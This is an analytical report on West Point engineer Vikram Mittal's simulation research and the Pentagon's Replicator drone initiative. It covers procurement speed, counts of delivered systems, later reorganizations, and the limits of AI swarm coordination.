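# Vikram Mittal, drone swarms and the Pentagon's Replicator initiative

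## Who Vikram Mittal is and what Replicator set out to do

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Pentagon's Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. The plan was to buy and field thousands of fairly cheap drones and other autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. Vikram Mittal is an engineer at the United States Military Academy at West Point who studies, mostly through simulation, what new machines do for soldiers and how enemies respond to them.

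Vikram Mittal is an associate professor of systems engineering at West Point and directs the academy's program in that subject, according to his faculty page, *Dr Vik Mittal*. His research interests are combat simulation, robotics, engine knock and model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a whole system in one linked computer model instead of separate documents. He studied aeronautics at Caltech and engineering at Oxford, then earned a doctorate at MIT in 2009 on fuel octane and engine performance. Before West Point, he designed power systems for robots in the Vehicles and Robotics Group at Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization, according to *Dr. Vikram Mittal*, a biography from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. He is a combat veteran and a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve.

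Mittal has covered aerospace and defense for Forbes.com since 2020 and has an author page at IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The research for this report did not include his Forbes columns. A short search elsewhere, which did not cover interviews, found no assessment of Replicator by him. He does express views on autonomy, drones and military supply in his academic papers.

### Mittal's work on autonomous systems

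The broadest of these papers is *Potential for Army Integration of Autonomous Systems by Warfighting Function* (2019), which he wrote with Thomas Ryan, then an Army major, for the Army journal *Military Review*. To assess how much of the Army's work machines could take over, Ryan and Mittal rated 205 tasks from Army doctrine by the highest level of autonomy each could reach, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0 a human does everything, as in a traditional car. At level 1 the machine helps, as cruise control does. At level 2 the human manages the machine, like the backup driver in a self-driving car, and at level 3 the machine works alone.

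Six rules set the maximum level of autonomy for each task. Machines should take on work that is dangerous, heavy on computation or very dull. Humans should remain in command and in jobs that depend on human contact, such as chaplaincy. No change may make the Army worse at its missions. The sixth rule, which requires human judgment in any activity that involves killing a person, had the largest effect on combat tasks. Reconnaissance, laying smoke, and air and missile defense reached levels 2 to 3, while direct fire and tactical maneuver reached 0 to 1. Ryan and Mittal concluded that autonomy is more useful in defense than in attack.

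That conclusion is the judgment of two informed people, not an experimental result, and it depends heavily on the sixth rule. They cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as groundwork for the rule, but the directive calls for an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, which is a looser standard than a human decision behind every shot. They also rated air defense highly because it "does not require killing humans", which is true when the targets are missiles and drones but not when they are crewed aircraft.

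In the same article, Ryan and Mittal describe the idea of dropping large numbers of robot combatants onto a battlefield as science fiction. They meant ground robots that replace soldiers, and they wrote this four years before Replicator was announced, so it was not a judgment on Replicator. Elsewhere in the article they imagine machines working together in a scenario where a commander draws a position on a map, and a team of autonomous systems surveys the ground, designs the fortifications and builds them before any soldier arrives.

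Mittal has tested narrower cases in the Infantry Warrior Simulation, or IWARS, a program that runs small firefights many times, with chance varying the result. In 2020 he and Jacob Kelley, a West Point senior, used it to model adding a single robot to an infantry unit. For their paper, *Integrating Autonomous Systems into Military Units*, they ran each version of two scenarios 50 times.

In the first scenario four soldiers break into a room and fight four enemies. A remote-controlled robot goes in ahead of them, breaches the door and reports where the enemies are. Average friendly casualties rose from 3.64 to 3.88 with this robot, because the soldier with the controller had to put it away and pick up a weapon, so the other three went in without the fourth. A fully autonomous robot made no statistically significant difference. In the second scenario a squad walks into an ambush and calls in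 mortar fire. The robot carried the soldiers' equipment and directed the fire, and the squad lost fewer people and hit more of the enemy, whether the robot followed a soldier or moved on its own.

Neither result is strong evidence. The rise in the first scenario is about a quarter of a casualty, with a p-value of 0.041 (the chance of a gap at least that large if the robot made no difference), and it was one of several comparisons. The gain in the second came partly from the modelers' assumptions. They gave the unburdened soldiers a faster sprint, made the shells more accurate and assumed that communication with the robot never failed. Kelley and Mittal concede much of this in their discussion of limits, but in their abstract they report a general gain in lethality and survivability, which the room-clearing scenario does not support.

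Mittal dropped the generous assumption of perfect communication in another paper, *Modeling the Effects of a Cyber-Attack on the Tactical Edge*, written with Lesinski and Dabkowski. The paper simulates a squad moving through a town with a surveillance drone overhead and an ambush waiting on the main street. In one version, the drone works, and the squad leader sees the ambush and takes a longer side street. In the other, the enemy jams the video enough to hide the ambushers but not enough to make the squad distrust it, and the squad walks into the ambush. Over 100 runs of each version, jamming raised the squad's average deaths from 3.07 to 5.21 and cut its share of wins from 100% to 89%.

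Jamming doesn't always work, so Mittal and his co-authors weighted the two outcomes. If *p* is the probability that the enemy detects the drone's signal, multiplied by the probability that it then exploits the signal, the squad's expected deaths are

3.07 × (1 − *p*) + 5.21 × *p*

At *p* = 0.5, that comes to 4.14. But the comparison is with a working drone, and there was no third version without a drone. A squad with no drone might well have taken the main street too, because it is the shorter walk. The extra 2.14 deaths therefore reflect the benefit of a working drone at least as much as the harm from a jammed one.

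Opponents can also adapt to a drone. Mittal and several co-authors studied quadcopters armed with grenades, first in a virtual simulation with human participants and then in IWARS to quantify the changes in behavior. The quadcopters disrupted the soldiers at first, but after seven rounds the soldiers had changed their tactics enough to weaken the effect. Seven rounds in a simulator can't be converted into days at war, but the study is a reason to be wary of any estimate of a drone's value that holds the enemy's behavior fixed, as the room-clearing and ambush models did.

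Mittal's answer to this problem is to plan for the countermeasure while the weapon is still being designed. In *Combining Wargaming With Modeling and Simulation to Project Future Military Technology Requirements*, Mittal and Davidson (2021) had teams play the friendly and enemy sides after the introduction of a new system, an armored exoskeleton. They used the game to forecast how the enemy would counter it, and simulation to estimate the change in soldiers' survivability and lethality. The results went into the plan for developing the exoskeleton. The approach grew out of earlier work on using each method to improve the other. *Models of Models* (Mittal, Demarest and colleagues, 2017) described using simulation to set up a wargame and check its rules, and using the game's results as data for more detailed models.

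His closest work on defense production concerns a battery. *Evaluating Different Power Solutions for Medium Caliber, Counter-Drone Rounds* (Aguilar, Carpenter and colleagues, 2023), which Mittal co-wrote, looked at 30 mm ammunition for shooting down drones. The rounds need to power electronics for functions such as exploding near the target. The existing battery keeps its liquid electrolyte separate until firing, so it can be stored for many years. Workers have to do much of the assembly by hand, which makes the battery expensive and scarce, and it was holding up supply of the whole round.

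The team scored seven batteries on properties such as shelf life, size and monthly availability, then added up the weighted scores. Shelf life had the most weight. Its score was *y* = 10*x* − 100, where *x* is the life in years, so a ten-year battery scored 0 and a twenty-year battery scored 100. The existing battery had the highest total, 82.18, and cost $180. A lithium cell from the aerospace and vehicle industry totaled 68.03 and cost $5.

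The existing battery's lead may come entirely from the Army's rule that ammunition must last twenty years. Shelf life accounts for 100 of the 365 units of weight in the team's table, so a cell that lasts only ten years, as the cheap ones typically do, loses about 27 points on that measure alone, nearly twice the gap between the two batteries' scores. The team suggested that the rule makes little sense here, since drones will have changed so much within ten years that the rounds would be obsolete anyway. The argument is good, but nobody had used the cheap cells in military equipment, and fitting them could mean redesigning the inside of the round.

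Mittal has kept working on related machines. The program for West Point's April *General Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference* (2026) lists papers by him and his students on ground sensors that work with drones and on autonomous bridges for crossing rivers.

### The target and the deadline

Replicator was meant from the start to get machines to the armed forces and to show that the Pentagon, whose buying process is notoriously slow, could move faster. The drone industry liked the second purpose at least as much as the first. On the day of the announcement, DroneLife (2023) carried a statement from the industry association AUVSI that praised the goal of overcoming "acquisition challenges" and urged the Pentagon to invest in commercial systems as well as military ones. Much of the work fell to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for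 military use.

In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman draw lessons for reform from the initiative, including how to set goals and align incentives. They know the program from the inside, but they also have a stake in how people remember it.

Replicator's public target never set an exact number of machines, which makes it hard to judge whether the initiative succeeded. In December 2024, Aditi Kumar, the DIU's deputy director, described the target as "multiple thousands of attritable, autonomous systems in multiple domains", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Domains are settings for combat, such as the air, the land or the sea. Either two thousand or nine thousand machines would fit Kumar's description, which also doesn't specify how many should be large or small, or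 how many should operate in the air or at sea.

The deadline is firmer, though sources differ by a month. Eighteen to 24 months after the announcement is late February to late August 2025. Kumar gave July 2025 as the end date. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave August and reported that after two years the program had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract.

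In a memo of 27 September 2024, Lloyd Austin, then the secretary of defense, announced a second program, Replicator 2, to defend against small drones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasted it with the offensive focus of the original. "Replicator" without a number here means the 2023 initiative.

### Why thousands of drones may not be a swarm

The Pentagon calls a machine "attritable" if it is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it in use. An attritable drone may come back and fly again, so the word doesn't quite mean disposable. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event on Replicator explained it as not having to worry too much about "everyone" coming home. The term sets no price limit. The losses a commander can accept depend on the mission and on how soon replacements will arrive.

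In this report, an autonomous system carries out some or all of a task without continuous human control. Usage varies, including within Mittal's own work. Kelley and Mittal count a remote-controlled robot as the lowest level of autonomy, but this definition excludes a machine that a person steers the whole time. A drone that flies itself to a chosen point and then waits for an operator to pick a target navigates autonomously, but a human controls its use of force.

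A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. SAE International's *Drone Swarms* (2020) uses the example of the 2016 light show at Disney World, where hundreds of Intel drones flew in formation to music. The drones followed a prewritten script and could not respond to what was around them. A thousand soldiers who each fly one drone at the same enemy don't have a swarm either, even if it looks like one to the enemy.

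Most military drones have worked in that separate way. Army Major John Bolen, who wants the Army to create dedicated swarm units, compares them to the tanks and aircraft of the First World War. Bolen (2025) writes in *Achtung—Swarm!* that armies have used drones singly or in small groups for reconnaissance and precision strikes.

Public discussion of Replicator often blurs the difference between a swarm and a large number of drones. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, a critical report on the program, uses "swarm" for the whole effort to send thousands of cheap drones against China. The speaker at Brookings was more careful, saying the systems might operate as swarms but also individually. Kumar's version of the goal doesn't include coordination, so three thousand drones with separate operators could meet it without forming a swarm. A dozen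 drones that share what they detect and divide up the targets would be a swarm, but they would barely add to the count.

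## Whether thousands of systems could be fielded in two years

The Pentagon usually needs most of a decade to turn an idea for a weapon into a working production line. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, described the timetable to a House subcommittee in October 2023. According to his *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), the military takes two to three years to formally state what it needs, three more to get the weapon into the budget, and almost two to choose a contractor. The contractor then spends 18 to 24 months building the line, which alone would have used up all the time Replicator had.

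To field thousands of systems in two years, officials had to cut about eight years of decision-making to a few months and get most of the systems from factories that were already running.

### The case that it could be done

Hicks and Sherman describe a plan built around both conditions. Before the announcement, a small team checked whether suitable designs already existed in programs that Congress had funded or that the Pentagon had included in its next budget request. The military services would nominate the systems, so no one had to invent new ones. The team estimated the cost at about $500 million a year for two years and expected existing budgets to cover the first year.

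Replicator saved the most time on approvals. Normally a regional command requests a capability, the Joint Staff and then a military service review the request, and each office passes a memo to the next. Stating the need and picking a system this way can take one to two years. For Replicator, the officials settled the matter on one secure call. Meanwhile, other staff estimated prices, looked for contracts they could reuse and asked how much the existing production lines could make. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met the responsible leaders every quarter to clear obstacles. These meetings mattered because a program needs the cooperation of many Pentagon offices, any of which can block it.

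The method worked for selecting systems. Hicks approved the first group in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, and the first deliveries followed in spring 2024.

Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, had set a partial precedent by rushing mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, relying on proven technology and keeping requirements to a minimum. But Hicks and Sherman quote the trucks' former Marine Corps program manager, who credited steady support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget". Replicator had similar support but a limited budget.

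Replicator's money also came late. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget in March 2024, six months behind schedule and only 17 months before the outer deadline. It passed no regular defense budget for 2025 and held spending near the old levels. Hicks and Sherman fairly call this a complete breakdown of the normal process, but they also report that the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such stopgaps since 2011, so relying on punctual budgets was a known risk.

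### What Clark and Greenwalt told Congress

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, submitted testimony for the same hearing. Clark (2023) saw little evidence that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of militarily useful machines in two years. The Pentagon had bought so few that companies had no reason to expand, and some that did invest had lost money or left the business.

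Clark thought production was the smaller problem, though. China is close to the likely battlefields and can concentrate on fighting American forces, while the United States has commitments around the world. So China can field targets more cheaply, and in greater numbers, than the United States can hit them. If the Pentagon competed on numbers alone, he argued, it would always be catching up.

Clark's alternative was to start with a problem that a commander has now and reorganize the work around machines that already exist. He compared two ways to automate a warehouse. A company can try to build a robot that does everything a worker does, including recognizing and picking up objects of any shape, or it can buy simple, already practical carts that bring the shelves to a human picker. Similarly, the Air Force could use its planned drone wingmen to jam enemy electronics before using them to dodge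 defenses and drop weapons. Clark wanted Congress to give three Pentagon offices the money and authority to run this cycle of experimenting, integrating software and buying.

Clark's approach resembles Hicks's plan in that both relied on existing designs and on commanders' requests. They differ on how to measure success. Clark would have asked which military problem the drones solved, which a delivery count doesn't show. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, raises a related doubt about whether the chosen systems have enough range for the Pacific.

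Greenwalt was more supportive of the goal but had less trust in the Pentagon. Because Replicator had to use existing funds, he expected the services to game it. They might propose complicated projects that were nowhere near ready, or hold back finished drones for fear of losing the money to something else. He warned that secrecy would leave manufacturers guessing what to build. He also thought that moving money between accounts, which needs approval from Congress above a certain sum, would be too slow for most of the effort.

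Mittal proposed using powers the Pentagon already had. One emergency authority let it shift up to $800 million and notify Congress afterward. Another allowed agreements outside standard contracting rules, which he would have used to hold a prototype contest lasting a few months and then go straight to production. The troops using the drones, rather than an outside testing office, would evaluate them. The Congressional Research Service quotes his warning that the acquisition system is "simply not capable" of Replicator's pace except in rare cases, but omits his conclusion that Replicator's objectives "can be achieved" with money, a change of culture and these existing powers.

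Greenwalt's prediction about money was about half right. The Pentagon asked to move funds in early 2024. Senate appropriators took the money from the sources the Pentagon had offered and wrote it into the overdue 2024 budget instead of waiting for four committees to review the request. This was a success for Hicks's team, which had spent months cultivating those senators, but the money was still tied to the overdue budget.

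Hicks and Sherman favored secrecy because they feared that China would steal designs and plans, and they shared details privately with companies that held security clearances. But many of the firms they most wanted were startups that also had to show results to private investors. Some potential suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing".

### Systems ordered, delivered, fielded and ready to use

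The Pentagon has named only some of what it chose. The Congressional Research Service lists four confirmed aircraft:

- the Switchblade 600 from AeroVironment, a loitering munition, meaning a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it
- the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X, both from Anduril
- the C-100 from Performance Drone Works.

It adds two reported choices, Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle and Fortem's DroneHunter F700, which is built to stop other drones. The Pentagon also confirmed that it had picked uncrewed boats, which it did not name, and seven companies to supply autonomy and control software.

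By August 2024, the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024). In November, it announced a second group of systems, with more emphasis on software that lets different machines work together. About three-quarters of the companies that received awards were non-traditional contractors, which had done little or no conventional defense work.

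A contract is only an order. A system is delivered when the manufacturer hands it over, and fielded when a military unit has it for use. The unit still needs trained operators, spare parts and working communications before the drone is useful in combat. Much of the argument over Replicator's record comes from officials and reporters failing to distinguish between these stages.

Official statements were optimistic but hard to check. In December 2024 Aditi Kumar of the DIU said the program was on track, and Hicks repeated that forecast in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. On 18 June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, told the Senate that Replicator had "made enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", which could be true whether 200 or 2,000 had been delivered.

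The figure of "hundreds" comes from a former military official at the DIU, who spoke at a Brookings event that August. He said that hundreds of systems had been delivered by the time he left in June. Thousands more, he said, were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". The Congressional Research Service links to this event for its statement that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025. It attributes the figure to one former official, but it changes "delivered" to "fielded" and applies a June count to the summer.

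If fewer than 1,000 systems arrived in the first year or so of deliveries, more than 1,000 had to arrive between late June and late August to reach even 2,000, the lowest reading of the target. A factory ramp-up could have produced that many, but there is no public sign of one. Hicks and Sherman, who had good reason to cite a higher number, write that they cannot say whether industry met the goal in time. A Washington Times review in November 2025 also concluded that the program seemed to have fielded hundreds, and noted that the exact figure is classified, according to DroneXL (2026).

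The Pentagon probably missed the target, though the public evidence is thin and the number of systems it fielded is secret. It also classified its spending plan for the first group of systems and has withheld much of the list of what it bought.

Even less is public about units that can use the drones. Hicks said in August 2024 that the first units had finished training on Replicator equipment. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, called the program "very much alive" and said his forces were exercising with it. Neither said how many units were trained or how many drones worked.

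The gap between orders and deliveries suggests that Clark and Greenwalt were right about the schedule, but that Greenwalt was too pessimistic about how fast the Pentagon could choose systems. Officials picked them in months and ordered thousands. The delay came afterward, from some mix of late funding and slow production. High winds and wildfires in Southern California were one documented cause. AeroVironment told investors in March 2025 that they had temporarily shut down its manufacturing, though it was only one of several suppliers.

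### Who took over, and what arrived by late 2026

In the second half of 2025, the Pentagon moved the original Replicator portfolio from the DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported that delays were one reason. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) adds that Replicator had no permanent home or consistent funding, and that Congress had criticized its progress.

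The group started with $226 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, but $53.6 billion of that depended on a separate spending bill that looked increasingly unlikely to pass by September 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). Without that bill, the group could be left with $1 billion, which is still more than four times its 2026 budget and about as much as Replicator planned to spend in two years.

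Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference that all of its systems are classified, so there is no public tally of what it has delivered. He described visiting a Special Forces group in Alabama that was exercising with six to eight drone systems that each required different skills. Marks wanted to cut that number to one or two. These may not have been Replicator drones, but a program that buys many designs from many companies can easily create the same problem.

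Hegseth reorganized the work again on 29 June 2026. His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), placed the group under a new office with authority over most of the military's smaller drones and over its defenses against drones. The Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. Three years after Replicator began, the memo still described the United States as "slow to field these capabilities at scale".

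In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and appointed Owen West to help lead the preparatory team (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). West is the DIU's director and also heads the new drone office. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the team's leaders had issued near-term deadlines.

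The best public count of deliveries is a Pentagon release of 4 November 2026, which Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reprinted. It credits West's office with these deliveries during the year, at a cost of about $782 million:

| Type of system | Number |
|---|---|
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 |
| Surface and underwater vessels | More than 100 |
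| Counter-drone systems | More than 24,000 |

About 94% of the headline total of 25,000 is counter-drone equipment, which was the focus of Replicator 2. The attack drones and vessels, which are closer to the 2023 plan, come to about 1,400. All of them went to the command responsible for the Middle East, while Replicator was meant for the Pacific. The release doesn't mention Replicator, and it uses "delivered" and "fielded" for the same machines. It shows that the Pentagon can now deliver attack drones by the thousand in a year, but not that the original order arrived in full.

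### Whether faster buying was the real achievement

Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator "was never just about buying drones". They have a point, because reform was part of the plan from the start. The speed of the first selection and the share of awards that went to newcomers both support their claim. So does the fact that the work continued under a new president who rejected much else from the previous administration.

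The name Replicator implied a process that the Pentagon could repeat, but the second attempt was slower. The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase on 11 January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's memo. The original program went from announcement to first deliveries in about nine months. A change of administration and the missing 2025 budget explain some of the difference. Still, if the reform works only when a particular deputy secretary reads weekly updates, it hasn't changed the system much.

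It is also hard to know what would have happened without Replicator. The services nominated drones that were often already in their budgets, so some of the deliveries might have come anyway. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East also gave the Pentagon strong reasons to buy more drones. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their own reading of the budget lines, that a July 2025 spending law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had backed, but this doesn't show that Replicator caused the spending.

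Hegseth's 2026 Department of War memo also complicates their case. It gives one manager the power to direct the services' drone budgets and contracts, and to decide when a system is ready for mass production. Hicks had left purchasing with the services, partly because Senate appropriators preferred it and partly because she thought a central office would produce no lasting change. The new leaders evidently didn't think the services had learned to move fast without being told, though they may have had other reasons to reorganize.

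## What AI coordination adds to large numbers of drones

AI coordination is worth adding only if it lets a group of drones do something that the same number of drones flown separately can't. Supporters mainly expect it to reduce duplicated effort and require fewer operators. Both gains are plausible, but the largest measured benefit of AI in combat drones so far has come from helping individual drones reach their targets, not from coordinating them.

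### How a swarm divides the work

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. They share what their sensors detect, so a missile launcher that one drone finds soon appears on every drone's map. Software then assigns tasks, for example by estimating how long each drone would take to reach each target and picking the quickest. Each drone also tracks its neighbors and steers away from any that come too close. If a drone stops responding, the software treats it as lost and gives its unfinished tasks to the others.

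Task assignment spreads drones across targets. Suppose ten drones face ten targets, and each operator picks a target at random because the operators can't talk to each other. The chance that no drone goes to a given target is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average three or four targets get no drone while others get two or more. Ten coordinated drones would cover all ten targets. Random choice is close to a worst case, since real operators usually divide up targets by radio.

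Three common methods of moving the group differ in the information each drone needs. In leader-follower coordination, each drone follows the one in front. In flocking, which has no leader, each drone keeps its distance from its neighbors, matches their speed and direction, and stays near the middle of the group. In shared-marker coordination, drones leave marks for others to find, as ants leave scent. The marks could be entries on a digital map that fade with time, so that old information loses its influence.

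In 50,000 simulated trials, the three methods were compared at getting a required number of drones through randomly placed obstacles to a target area. Flocking succeeded most often and remained effective at every threat level, though its results varied with how many drones had to arrive. Leader-follower did badly where threats were dense but improved when the mission required more arrivals. This improvement is surprising because a higher requirement should make success harder, and it may reflect other settings that differed between scenarios. Shared markers did poorly, and changing how fast they faded made little difference. The trials measured how well a group moves but not how well it divides up targets, and a real enemy wouldn't place its defenses at random.

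### How many operators a large fleet needs

AI coordination could reduce the number of people needed to operate a drone fleet. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones would need 1,000 operators if each drone needed its own, but 50 if one person could supervise 20 drones.

Those 950 people matter because good pilots take time to train. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Jake Steckler (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian soldiers, someone who flies using a drone's camera feed needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

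But the saving depends on one person being able to supervise 20 drones, which depends on how much help the drones need. Over ten minutes, a person supervising 20 drones has 30 seconds for each, which is plenty if most of them fly without trouble. If jamming or bad weather raises the need to a minute each, one person can handle only ten, and the fleet needs 100 operators. The work also comes in bursts. If all 20 drones find possible targets at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits nine and a half minutes for its turn.

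Self-driving taxis suggest that the need for human help is hard to eliminate. Waymo's cars carry bulky sensors and drive only on roads the company has validated, yet Waymo still uses remote operators to guide them through difficult situations. A small expendable drone has much less room for sensors and computers, and the enemy is trying to shoot it down.

The Army has already seen how drones can add to a busy crew's work. In 2014 it began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer whose squadron took part, writes that the Apache crews already had too much to do and little capacity to troubleshoot the drone connection. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. Workload was only part of the problem, because the Shadow was also old and slow to launch. Kelley and Mittal's simulated room-clearing robot had a similar drawback,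 because the soldier holding the controller couldn't fight.

The fleet would need launch crews, mechanics and planners as well as the fifty supervisors, and all of them would need training and doctrine. According to Steckler, Replicator came with no new doctrine, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. The Pentagon is only now organizing careers around these machines. Vincent reported that a memo of 30 November 2026 set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields.

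### Why large fleets may need autonomy

Jamming gives the Pentagon another reason to want autonomy. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the GPS signal the drone uses to navigate. Jamming is less effective against a drone that can navigate by camera and finish an attack on a target its pilot has already chosen.

Steckler cites a March 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, getting 100 drones to their targets takes about 670 launches without the software and about 130 with it. The strikes were still imprecise, so the number of targets destroyed may not have risen as much.

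That gain doesn't require drones to coordinate, and the evidence that coordination itself helps is weaker. In *Simulating autonomous drone behaviors in an anti-access area denial (A2AD) environment*, Martinez, Champagne and LaCasse (2024) modeled drones, attack helicopters and long-range weapons fighting an enemy air-defense network. They rated autonomy by a drone's ability to act alone, cooperate and adapt. Low levels of autonomy raised survivability by 20.74% and lethality by 5.52%, but these figures don't isolate the effect of cooperation.

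In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired drones with Apache helicopters, and people coordinated them. Steckler reports that the brigade commander, A.T. Ball, put the mission success rate at 80% when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked as a team. These figures come from one commander and concern a few aircraft with crews, not a swarm.

Another, simpler answer to jamming is a fiber-optic cable. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail one back to the pilot, and radio jamming can't affect the signal inside it. Each drone still needs a pilot, but an army with plenty of pilots near the front may accept that. The case for autonomy is stronger in the Pacific, where distances are far too great for a cable.

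### Broken links, mistaken targets and incompatible software

Drones in a swarm have to exchange data, which gives the swarm a weakness that a lone autonomous drone doesn't have. If jamming splits a swarm in two, both halves may send drones to the same target, or neither may. In *Drone swarms: coming (sometime) to a war near you* (2021), Maaike Verbruggen pointed out that swarms need a lot of bandwidth, while small, cheap drones have little energy, processing power or communication equipment.

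Recognition errors are a problem for any autonomous weapon. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on a drone-sized computer perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Drones also have to tell working vehicles from wrecks and from the inflatable and plywood decoys that both armies in Ukraine use. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

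Coordination could reduce such errors or make them worse. Several drones looking from different angles might catch a mistake that a single drone would miss. But if they all run the same model, the same decoy may fool all of them. Sharing observations can also spread one drone's false report to the whole swarm.

Drones from different manufacturers can't coordinate until someone makes their software work together. In Ukraine this takes hours of engineering because the aircraft vary so much. Even drones that never exchange data can interfere with one another's radio frequencies. Replicator had this compatibility problem from the beginning because it bought air and sea drones from several companies.

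### The software Replicator ordered

The DIU tried to solve the compatibility and jamming problems with two software efforts. It asked for proposals in July 2024, and 251 companies responded, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024). It announced seven winners on 20 November in *Defense Innovation Unit Announces Software Vendors to Support Replicator* (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

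Four of the winners, Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat, were to work on the network in an effort called Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology, or ORIENT. According to Defense Daily, the DIU asked for a way for operators to redirect many types of drones in real time over links that an enemy might interrupt, especially in naval operations in the Pacific. It preferred systems that could join and leave the network automatically.

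Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were selected for the other effort, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT). Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reported that ACT was meant to automate the coordination of very large swarms. A U.S. Indo-Pacific Command release on Replicator described software that resists jamming and is "capable of coordinating hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets."

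Anduril went further in its own announcement, published by ASDNews as *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), and promised to coordinate thousands of machines where an enemy blocks both communications and satellite navigation. Drones with no communications could coordinate only by following a plan loaded before launch or by watching each other, so the promise makes more sense if a weak or occasional link survives.

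These were aims rather than test results. DefenseScoop reported that the seven contracts were for prototypes, and the DIU did not disclose their value or schedule, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

Steckler writes that most of the drones Replicator had delivered by August 2025 were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Limited early testing had left them unprepared for the jamming there. Steckler doesn't distinguish between versions of the Switchblade, and Replicator bought the 600, so the criticism may not fully apply. Still, the Switchblade's record in Ukraine is a reason not to assume that software will resist jamming just because the order required it.

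### Swarm sizes in tests and in combat

Militaries have flown large groups of drones for years. Verbruggen describes a US test of more than 100 Perdix micro-drones in 2017 and a reported Chinese flight of 67 the year before, but considers neither a fully developed swarm. Most outdoor tests at that time used few drones and simple missions. In December 2020, the US military's Golden Horde program tested swarming software on only two weapons, and they bombed the wrong target.

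Ukraine offers evidence from combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an undated summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes software from the startup Swarmer that Ukrainian units had used against Russian forces for most of a year. The numbers vary greatly with what one counts:

| Measure of Swarmer's software | Drones |
|---|---|
| Design limit | 690 |
| Test in preparation | 100 |
| Largest successful test | 25 |
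| Typical combat use | 3 |

In a typical mission, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator marks targets on the scout's video and orders the strike. The software sets each bomber's attack time based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. To limit exposure to jamming, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, so an order to abort may be delayed.

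An operator, a planner and a navigator run the mission together. This is one person per drone, the same ratio as in the 1,000-operator fleet, but it may still save some labor, since a single drone in Ukraine often needs a whole crew. If the same three-person crew could run 25 drones in combat, a fleet of 1,000 would need 40 crews, or 120 people.

Later evidence doesn't show that ordinary use has reached the design limit. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called the state of swarming "overstated". The company sells $300 guidance modules for individual drones, so it has a commercial reason to play down swarms. But Steckler reached a similar view in August 2026, calling swarming immature and noting that every swarm still had at least one pilot controlling it.

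The Wall Street Journal summary's description of swarms as a "battlefield staple" is true only of small groups, if at all. One Ukrainian unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times. At three drones a mission, that is a little over 300 drone flights, while Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day.

### What Pentagon policy requires of human supervisors

Hicks approved the current public rules on autonomous weapons on 25 January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

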